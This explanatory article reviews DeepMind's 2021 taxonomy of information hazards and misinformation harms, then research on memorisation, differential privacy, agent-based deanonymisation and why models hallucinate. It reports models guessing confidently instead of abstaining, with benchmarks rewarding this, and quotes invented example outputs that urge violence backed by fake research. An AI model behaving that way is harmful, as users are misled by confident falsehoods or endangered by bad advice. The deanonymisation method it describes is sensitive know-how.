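# Information hazards and misinformation harms in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language-model risks

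## What the 2021 report put in the two risk areas

A language model is a computer system trained on text to assign probabilities to what comes next, and a program can use those probabilities to generate answers to questions. A true answer can harm people by exposing private information or giving someone dangerous knowledge, while a false answer can do harm if someone believes it.

In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which described 21 risks in six areas. Two of the areas are "information hazards", which covers harmful truths, and "misinformation harms", which covers falsehoods. The other four cover discrimination and toxic language, malicious uses, the effects of conversing with a machine, and economic and environmental damage. The report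 has 23 authors, all at DeepMind, three of whom also had a post at a university.

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the authors had models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind. They considered the risks of operating models that handle text, and left out the harms of training them, systems that combine text with images or robotics, and anything that would require capabilities several years away. They also left out benefits, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a given model is worth deploying. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues explained in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), the conference version of the report, that they developed the list in workshops among DeepMind researchers, then checked it against a wide reading of the literature.

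The report labels each risk "observed" if people had already seen it in language models, or "anticipated" if the authors expected it but evidence was still needed. The labels don't indicate how often the harm occurs or how bad it is.

### How a language model produces text

Developers start from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into small units such as words. The model's task is to give a probability to each possible next unit, given all the units before it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities yields the probability of a whole sequence:

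p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of "dolphins are mammals" depends on how likely a text is to open with "dolphins", how likely "are" is after "dolphins", and how likely "mammals" is after "dolphins are". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters so that each batch of real text becomes a little more probable. The model outputs a probability distribution, which a program uses to generate an answer. The program supplies the user's question, draws the next unit from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Always taking the most probable unit often works poorly, so developers use methods that favour likely continuations but allow some variation.

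Language models assign probabilities to text, and those probabilities don't directly depend on whether a sentence is true or whether the person it describes would want it known. Weidinger and colleagues traced both risk areas to this process. Information hazards arise when a model predicts private or safety-critical information that is in the training text or can be inferred from it. Misinformation harms arise when a model assigns high probability to material that is false, misleading, nonsensical or of poor quality. Because the same process produces both, the two areas have to be distinguished by something other than how the model generates the text.

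### The six risks

The 2021 report illustrates each of the six risks in these two areas with a short, invented exchange between a user and a model. The table shows all six exchanges.

| Area | Risk | Invented exchange | Label in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | A user asks where a named Facebook employee lives; the answer gives her street address | Observed |
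| Information hazards | Correctly inferring private information | A user asks about a politician's personal life; the answer pieces together visits to escorts and unacknowledged children from social media | Anticipated |
| Information hazards | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | A user asks for NASA's biggest security weakness; the answer gives classified information worked out from many documents | Anticipated |
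| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information | A user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India; the answer puts British drivers on the right | Observed |
| Misinformation harms | Causing material harm through false or poor information, as in medicine or law | A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision; the answer blames a hangover, though these are signs of an aneurysm | Observed |
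| Misinformation harms | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | A user keeps fighting with his wife; the answer cites invented research in favour of "physical escalation" | Observed |

In the 2021 report, "private" information is information about a person. "Sensitive" is a looser term that covers business secrets, military strategy and software flaws, as well as a grave diagnosis that a patient receives with no doctor present.

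### Truth and intent as dividing lines

The first area takes its name from a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Weidinger and colleagues adopted this definition and stressed that such harm does not require malice by the designer or a mistake by the user. For example, revealing a trade secret can damage a business even if everyone involved meant well.

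Truth is supposed to separate the two areas. It does so cleanly for the street address and the traffic rules, but less cleanly elsewhere. If a model wrongly infers a person's sexual orientation, the result is not an information hazard by the definition. The report still discussed the case under that heading, because an employer who acts on a wrong guess can discriminate just as unfairly as one who acts on a right one. The report also classed a factually correct answer to someone who asks how to end their life as an information hazard, and called it correct but poor because it doesn't point to a helpline. But it also said that leaving out critical information can be enough for a misinformation harm, so the same answer appears to fit both descriptions. The last risk in the table fits the distinction even less well. Advice to hit one's wife is harmful because someone may follow it, and it would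 be no better if the research behind it were real.

The report also uses intent to separate misinformation harms from malicious uses. It defines misinformation as false or misleading information without an explicit intent to mislead, and places disinformation, which has that intent, with the malicious uses. The 2022 version specified that the intent in question is the user's, so an answer's wording alone cannot show which category it belongs to. In one invented exchange, a user asks for an article accusing a vice president of running a child pornography ring, and the model writes it. This is disinformation, but the same article would have been misinformation if the model had produced it in reply to an innocent question. Weidinger and colleagues conceded in 2022 that determining the user's intent may be intractable or may itself intrude on users' privacy.

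The distinction between intended and unintended harm hardly holds for information hazards. The 2021 report's discussion of sensitive information includes malicious users, who might learn of unfixed software flaws from a model trained on programmers' online discussions. It also includes someone asking which members of parliament would be most open to a bribe. Even the exchange about the politician's personal life carries a note that the user intends to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass. This overlap with the risk area for malicious uses follows largely from Bostrom's definition of information hazards, which explicitly includes information that enables someone else to do harm. The report also cautions that disclosure can protect people, and expresses doubt that any simple remedy would avoid introducing new forms of censorship.

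### What the authors asked researchers to do

Developers did not usually test models for many of the 21 risks, and benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) existed for only some of them. Much of what Weidinger and colleagues asked for was better measurement, including more benchmarks, studies of people using the systems, and ethnographic work in the places that adopt them.

To reduce leaks, the 2021 report called for models that are less likely to reveal private data. It said developers should, in principle, remove such data before training. It also suggested differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model, but said this may be impractical for text gathered from the open web.

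Measuring a model's performance also requires a threshold for what is safe enough, such as how accurate a model must be before anyone offers it for medical questions. The report does not propose a figure. It asks who should set such thresholds, how to settle disagreements about them and how often to revise them, and it calls for involving a broad range of people. Thresholds should be stricter where the stakes are higher, and in some very high-stakes fields nobody may be able to give the necessary assurance for a language model.

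*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* uses a working definition of truth as correspondence with facts in the world. It notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "ground truth" in a thinner sense, to mean agreement with a labelled dataset. It says that how theories of truth bear on what a language model represents is an unresolved research challenge, and refers readers to its chapter on future research, but that chapter does not discuss the question.

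Finally, the report held that misinformation was not a problem for developers alone. A design team can stop an assistant from presenting as a submissive woman on its own, but the damage from false information depends on the society that receives it and on how well public debate can withstand falsehoods from any source. The report therefore called for joint action on misinformation by policymakers, civil society and others.

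### Revisions

The 2022 version kept the six areas but merged the six risks in the table into four. It grouped all leaks together, whether of personal data or of other secrets, and did the same with inferences. This grouping is arguably better, for a reason already given in the 2021 text. A leak and an inference may feel alike to the person exposed, but a leak requires that the information was in the training data, whereas a model can support an inference from patterns in data about other people. The two therefore call for different remedies. The merger also placed leaks of secrets, which the 2021 report had classed as anticipated, under an observed risk. The evidence for that risk included a coding assistant, Copilot, that had revealed working access keys for online services. Inference remained an anticipated risk. Advice to act unethically, previously a separate misinformation risk, became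 part of material harm.

A larger change came in 2023, when Google DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) extended the taxonomy to images, audio and video. It renamed the first area "Information and Safety Harms" and divided it into privacy infringements and the spread of dangerous information, such as instructions for making a new biological hazard. That example is closer to what many people now fear from true but harmful information than anything in the original three risks. In the misinformation area, the paper listed the erosion of trust in public information as a separate risk, whereas the 2021 report had treated it as one of the consequences of false answers.

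The 2023 authors also collected every relevant safety evaluation known to them up to 10 October of that year. They found 83 for the misrepresentation of social groups but few for information and safety harms. Most of the existing evaluations tested the systems in isolation. They argued that, for misinformation, such tests can establish how readily a system produces false statements, but studies of users are needed to find out whether people believe those statements, and studies of society to find out whether public trust suffers.

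### Later uses, and an objection

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them using an adapted version of the 2022 taxonomy. The team chose that taxonomy because it and its sister papers were among the most cited in their review, and its categories were among the most comprehensive. They then changed it where risks did not fit. For instance, it had no place for attacks on AI systems, so the first area, previously named with Bostrom's term "information hazards", became "Privacy & security". The second area became "Misinformation", with one part for false information and another for the loss of a shared reality.

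Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, used the taxonomy to organise questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate the questions, filled in the blanks where it had produced only templates, and reworked or dropped borderline cases. They sorted the remaining 939 questions under five of the six areas, with 248 under information hazards and 155 under misinformation harms. They divided the information hazards by whether the information at stake was an organisation's or an individual's, and ignored the difference between leaking and inferring that was central to the 2022 revision. They also moved advice to act unethically from misinformation to malicious uses, the second time in two years that this risk had been moved.

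The dataset suits information hazards better than misinformation harms because its questions were chosen for refusal. Refusing is sensible when someone asks for a person's home address. But the typical misinformation harm in the 2021 report begins with a reasonable question, such as one about traffic rules, and the dataset does not test whether a model answers such questions correctly, as it should.

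Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) raised a more general objection in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They argued that taxonomies of this kind are invaluable as maps of possible harms but too broad for assessing any particular application. False information, for example, may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing a story. They proposed a short card for each specific risk, recording who may suffer, what has to happen before the harm occurs, and sample outputs from real models. Each card must also state where its risk falls in existing taxonomies. They drew on two, including the one by Weidinger and colleagues. The objection applies to using the 2021 list as a test of a product, which Weidinger and colleagues had not proposed. They had excluded risks that depend on specific applications and held that what counts as safe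 enough may vary from one field to the next.

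## Private information that models repeat or infer

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues looked for ways to prevent leaks of private information through the data and the training method, because a model works as a "storage device" for its training data however people use it. Inferences about private information depend more on the application, and for these they proposed stopping models from making certain kinds of inference at all.

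### How researchers measure leaks

A model memorises a passage from its training data when it retains the passage in a form it can reproduce. Training makes some passages so probable that the model generates them word for word, even though it contains no list of documents.

Researchers measure memorisation in two main ways. They can prompt the model with text unrelated to the material they are looking for, then search its output for strings from the training data. This is close to what an ordinary user might see by chance. They can also give the model the start of a passage from the training data and check whether it generates the rest. This usually finds more, but an outsider could do it only if they already had the start of the passage. Neither method can prove that a model has memorised nothing, since a different prompt might still produce a memorised passage.

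The 2021 report's main evidence came from Carlini and colleagues, who sampled text from GPT-2 without any malicious prompting. They estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were copied from the training data. That figure includes all copied text, only some of which contained personal details. The report's other example was Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. ScatterLab had also uploaded a model to the code-sharing site GitHub along with data that exposed personal information. The company then faced a class-action lawsuit and was fined for harvesting users' data without consent. Only the chatbot's disclosures resulted from memorisation; the upload and the lack of consent would have been failures with any kind of software.

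### Differential privacy

Deleting private details before training helps only if developers can find them, whereas differential privacy covers every record, whether or not anybody has noticed that it is private. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible resulting models

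Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

Suppose ε is ln 2, so that e^ε is 2, and that without Maria's record, one training run in a million yields a model that generates her phone number by chance. Including her record can raise that to at most two in a million, ignoring δ. Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover what a model can learn about Maria from other people's records. If her brother's page gives the family's address, the model may learn it even if her record is left out.

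For each batch of training text, developers cap how much any one record can change the model's parameters, then add enough random noise to hide each record's contribution. Very large batches help because they make the noise smaller relative to what the records have in common.

When Weidinger and colleagues revised the taxonomy in 2022, researchers had used this method only to fine-tune small models, that is, to train existing models further on narrower datasets. No one yet knew whether it could work for training from scratch on web text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) showed that it could, with a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start on the same text collection as its Gemma 2 models. The privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4.

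A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so text about one person can span many records. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record. The protection weakens quickly as the same information appears in more records. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, ε is effectively 14, and the limit on the multiplier rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The guarantee is therefore strong for someone whose address is on a single web page but very weak if the address appears on many pages.

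The developers also tested for memorisation directly by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its next 50 with the original. They detected no copies, even when they allowed a tenth of the text to differ, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. The test would miss a phone number that appeared in otherwise new text, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence for short personal details.

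### What the guarantee costs

VaultGemma performs roughly like a non-private model from five years earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that it also makes more false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone, then used another model to split each article into claims and check them against the real article. The table's first three rows are benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues, and the last two are the share of claims that passed Ramesh and colleagues' check.

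| Measure (%) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

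The science result is the most informative. The articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2 XL could not have trained on them and VaultGemma probably had, yet VaultGemma did no better. The comparison with Gemma 3 is harder to interpret because that model also benefits from a newer training recipe. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data, scored about as well as Gemma 3, but the version tested has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma.

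Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise during training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so a model that has failed to learn a fact tends to state something else in its place. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Those thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which learned many facts with a stricter ε because it trained on far more text in far larger batches. But the underlying difficulty remains, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a private fact from a rare public one and suppresses both.

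### When one person's data affects another's

Without such a guarantee, the risk to one person depends partly on whose data is in the training data with theirs. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on encyclopedia text with email addresses inserted from the public archive of the energy company Enron. Each address appeared once. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of unrelated web text and searched the output for the addresses.

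Adding training data made the addresses already in it easier to extract. The researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of the collection and 283 from a model trained on all of it. Part of that increase came from the tenth of the addresses that were in every model's training data, for which extraction rose more than sevenfold as the rest of the training data grew.

When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and repeated the fine-tuning, the model output new addresses. It took four such rounds before the same prompts yielded no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, and retraining without any deletions exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The original model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, which suggests that they were close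 to being memorised from the start.

The researchers could not extract some addresses soon after the model had trained on them, but could extract them later, once it had trained on text containing similar names. When they removed the overlapping text, 167 of 177 such addresses no longer appeared. A test run right after training can therefore miss a leak that later fine-tuning causes.

These experiments cover only email addresses and fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that if a company honours a deletion request by removing one person's data and retraining, it may expose someone else's. Differential privacy would limit this effect too, because its guarantee applies to every outcome, including a model revealing a different person's address.

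### Leaks that are really guesses

A correct email address in a model's output doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Given the name John McCarthy, anyone might guess john.mccarthy@gmail.com. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest string of characters the two share by the length of the answer. A score near 1 means that the prompt contains nearly all of the answer.

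The researchers tested three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Given the text that immediately preceded each item in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average score was 0.90 for the addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it missed. It completed almost none of the addresses whose prompts scored below 0.5. When the researchers supplied only details such as a person's name, models produced the right address in at most 0.06% of attempts, and most of these were Gmail addresses built from the name. Strong cues led to correct answers even for addresses not in the training data.

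Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies have greatly overestimated the privacy risk. This seems right for addresses that follow from a name, since a stranger could guess them almost as well without the model. But their work doesn't refute the results of Borkar and colleagues, who used unrelated prompts and studied fine-tuning, which Luo and colleagues left out. It also doesn't show how much private information larger models retain. Memorisation tends to grow with model size, and many commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

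Models can also guess much more than email addresses. In a study reported by PPC Land (2026), Dimitri Staufer of TU Berlin and Kirsten Morehouse of Columbia University showed 303 EU residents what OpenAI's GPT-4o associated with their first and last names. Participants chose which attributes to check and judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct. Accuracy was 94.4% for sex or gender, 82.9% for sexual orientation and 74.3% for eye colour.

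The model seems to infer many of these details rather than recall them. Its accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones, although recall should work better for rare names because fewer people share them. Accuracy was much higher for people who thought their name revealed their national background (50.3%) than for those who did not (28.4%). The model could also be right about most people's sexual orientation by always guessing that they are heterosexual. Staufer and Morehouse checked for this and found that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which they took as a sign that the model links traits to particular names. But a name can suggest a country, and blue eyes are common in some countries. The best evidence for some memorisation is that accuracy was 60.8% for details that participants had made visible online and 32.2% for the rest, although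 the visible details may be easier to guess.

The audit therefore fits what Weidinger and colleagues meant by inference from patterns in other people's data. Removing a participant's own records from the training data would do little to prevent such inference. The participants were mostly unconcerned and regarded only 4% of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72% of them wanted to be able to have such data erased or corrected.

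### Identifying people from what they write

The 2021 report's exchange about a politician involved another kind of inference, based on the politician's own posts. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. Such a profile can still leave the writer anonymous, but in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went further and used language models to identify writers by name.

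To be able to check the results, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's activity, then gave the summary to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and abstained in nearly all the remaining cases, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

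The researchers tested a separate system, without web search, on matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set precision at 99% and measured recall, the share of all targets correctly found. The system, built on language models, reached 45.1% recall, compared with 0.1% for an older method that matched people by listed attributes.

These profiles are easier to identify than average. People who link their account to their real name have little reason to hide, and are likely to mention employers, cities and projects that a more careful person would leave out. Removing the link afterwards doesn't remove those clues. Accounts are much easier to match when they share more details. Lermen and colleagues split users' film comments on the discussion site Reddit into two artificial accounts per user and tried to match them. At 90% precision,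 they matched 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both accounts, but only 3.1% of those with a single film in common.

In the Hacker News tests, moreover, every target had a match to find. Lermen and colleagues express the effect of this on precision as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who have a match, T is the share of those whom the system identifies correctly, and W is the share whom it misidentifies. F is the share of people with no match for whom it names someone anyway. With π at 1, the agent's results give 90%. If only a tenth of targets had a match and F were 5%, a figure chosen here purely for illustration, precision would fall to 56%. An attacker can compensate by guessing only when very confident. On Reddit accounts split by date, the researchers estimated that one version of their system would still find about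 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

One test used people whose names the researchers did not know. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It gave names for 11 of them, and nine appear to be correct, though the researchers could only check them by hand.

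The models may have memorised who these people are, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in their training data. But allowing a model to reason for longer raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1%, which memorisation alone would not explain. Lermen and colleagues could not completely separate memorisation from reasoning, because developers rarely disclose what their models trained on.

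### Whether research has overweighted memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have given memorisation far too much attention. They used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, inference of personal attributes for 5.8%, and the gathering of scattered public facts about a person for 0.2%. Most of the rest, 43.6%, concerned companies exposing the user conversations they hold. This last problem does not clearly fit the 2021 distinction between leaks and inferences, because it can happen without a model repeating or inferring anything. In one case from January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database open to the public with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

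They think there is little risk in a model repeating text from its initial training word for word, especially if a passage appeared fewer than four times. They make an exception for fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets and goes over them more often. Later evidence largely supports them. Luo and colleagues found little memorisation of personal details from initial training, and Lermen and colleagues showed that gathering public clues can identify people at low cost. Borkar and colleagues' results support the exception for fine-tuning, although Mireshghallah also co-wrote that study.

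The paper counts are weaker evidence because they begin in 2016, years before any model could have done what Lermen and colleagues' agent did, and because the category for training-data leakage also includes work on stealing models. Memorisation may also look like a small problem partly because developers have worked to reduce it. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, each new generation of ordinary Gemma models memorised less than the one before because of changes in how Google built and trained them.

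Mireshghallah and Li are more convincing about remedies. Differential privacy would not have protected the Hacker News users, because the agent worked from their public posts and did not need a model trained on them. The 2021 proposal to stop models from making certain inferences also looks hard to implement. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such searches, since each step resembles ordinary summarising or ranking. They suggest that websites restrict bulk access to posts, which would make it harder to search for many people at once but would do less to protect one person whose posts anyone can read.

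## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

Language models state falsehoods even when they are trained without protection for private records, though adding that protection makes them state more. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that making models larger would not be enough to stop them from stating falsehoods. Their argument starts from the point that a likely sentence can be false.

### The argument of the 2021 report

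Web text contains novels, poems and jokes, as well as mistakes and lies. A model that matches this text must give some probability to "dragons live behind this mountain range". Such a sentence is harmless in a story, but the models of 2021 did not reliably keep such material out of factual answers. Frequency is also a poor guide to truth, since "pigs fly" is a common phrase. GPT-3 tended to favour common words, and could answer "America" when the right answer was a little-known place in Namibia.

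A model can state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which has the same form and may be false. Sentences with opposite meanings can also look almost identical. Two earlier models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly".

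Weidinger and colleagues held that the truth of a statement can depend on context that training text does not capture. Whether "Obama is president" is true depends on when someone says it, and whether "I like you" is true depends on who is speaking. They wrote that this arguably puts a theoretical limit on what language models can achieve, and concluded that scale would be insufficient for "fully resolving" the problem of false statements.

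The point about context is the weakest part of the argument, because much text carries a date and a developer can put today's date and a recent news report in the prompt. The Leila example is stronger, but the same recombination also lets a model produce true sentences that nobody has written before. So the example shows that a model can make errors, but not how many it must make.

### A minimum error rate

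In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models generate, and derived a minimum error rate for models trained on error-free text. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

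Their proof compares generating valid statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The recognition test asks a yes-or-no question about each item: is this valid? Half of the items follow the distribution of the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. Its answer counts as "yes" if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, and "no" otherwise. If C is the share of items it classifies wrongly, and G is the share of errors in the text it generates, then

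G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the share of real text above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training normally keeps δ small, because if δ were large, just scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its training score.

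The bound follows from the two ways a model can fail the test. If it accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to G. If it rejects valid statements that make up, for example, a fifth of real text, a calibrated model also puts a fifth of its own probability on rejected statements. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that fifth, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. The bound includes a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

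For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. If the model misclassifies 10% of test items and is perfectly calibrated, G is at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply, the ratio becomes 2/364 and the bound falls to 19.5%.

A model that has learned four-fifths of the birthdays and nothing about the rest would be expected to have a 10% classification error. It rejects every date for people in the unknown fifth, which is correct for half of the test items about them. But when it has to produce a date for one of these people, it is almost always wrong.

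### Facts that appear only once

The bound converts one error rate into another, so it is informative only if there is some reason to expect classification errors. Kalai and colleagues found one in facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

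G ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, a fifth of which appear only once, it must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, the correction for sample size is larger, so this minimum falls to about 8%.

The share of people whose birthdays appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how often a question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared there, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays turn up only once in a large sample, many more are probably missing from it. The model can still be right about the people who appear once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, contrasts such one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar,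 which do not produce unavoidable errors.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in 2024, for models that generate statements without being given a question. Under its basic assumptions, their bound weakened as the training text grew, so it did not rule out that enough data would eliminate hallucinations. They could rule this out only with an additional assumption. Das and Srivastava showed in *Innovation* in May 2026 that the additional assumption is unnecessary.

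They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training text. Suppose at most K statements are true, U is the set of statements absent from the training text, and the text gives no reason to think any statement in U is more likely to be true than another. Each statement in U then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. If that bound is one in a million, we can be 99% confident that at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. More data does not help as long as the model continues to produce new statements.

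The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which often fails in practice. For example, a model that has learned to add can give the correct sum of two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. Das and Srivastava also tested very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked innovation. But their judges checked only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether its claims were true. In their framework, a model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never goes beyond its training text, which would make it the "storage device" that Weidinger and colleagues worried about when discussing privacy.

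### Why models guess

Hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. It escapes the bound because its replies do not match the distribution of real text, which makes it badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the research, similarly argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when uncertain.

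Developers can teach a model to abstain after its initial training, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They explain what a model would do if its developers cared only about these scores, but they do not measure how much the scores affect actual training.

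Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. With the 75% threshold, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. It gains 0.2 points on average if p is 80% and loses 0.6 if p is 60%. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2 points, which is inconsistent with its own formula and would make answering worthwhile whenever p is above 67%. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the other tests reward guessing.

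### From TruthfulQA to the models of late 2026

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, is a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on it than smaller ones, and Weidinger and colleagues cited this result in their taxonomy. The test counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, so a model can get a high main score either by knowing the answers or by not committing to any.

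OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) made the separation clearer by recording whether each answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted. It has 4,326 short factual questions, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the code guide for the *Nature* paper. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, which covers six fields including law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. At launch in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

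Scores have risen considerably since then. In Artificial Analysis' results on the original version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the most accurate model, had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, so about 24% were wrong. Most of the improvement could come from the newer model having learned more facts.

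Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its accuracy works out to about 59%, but it answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly and mostly abstains on the rest.

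The choice between the two models depends on how serious an error is. The table applies Kalai and colleagues' penalties to these results. The figures are approximate, and either model might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated the higher penalties.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Claude Fable 5.1, points per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon, points per 100 questions |
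|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

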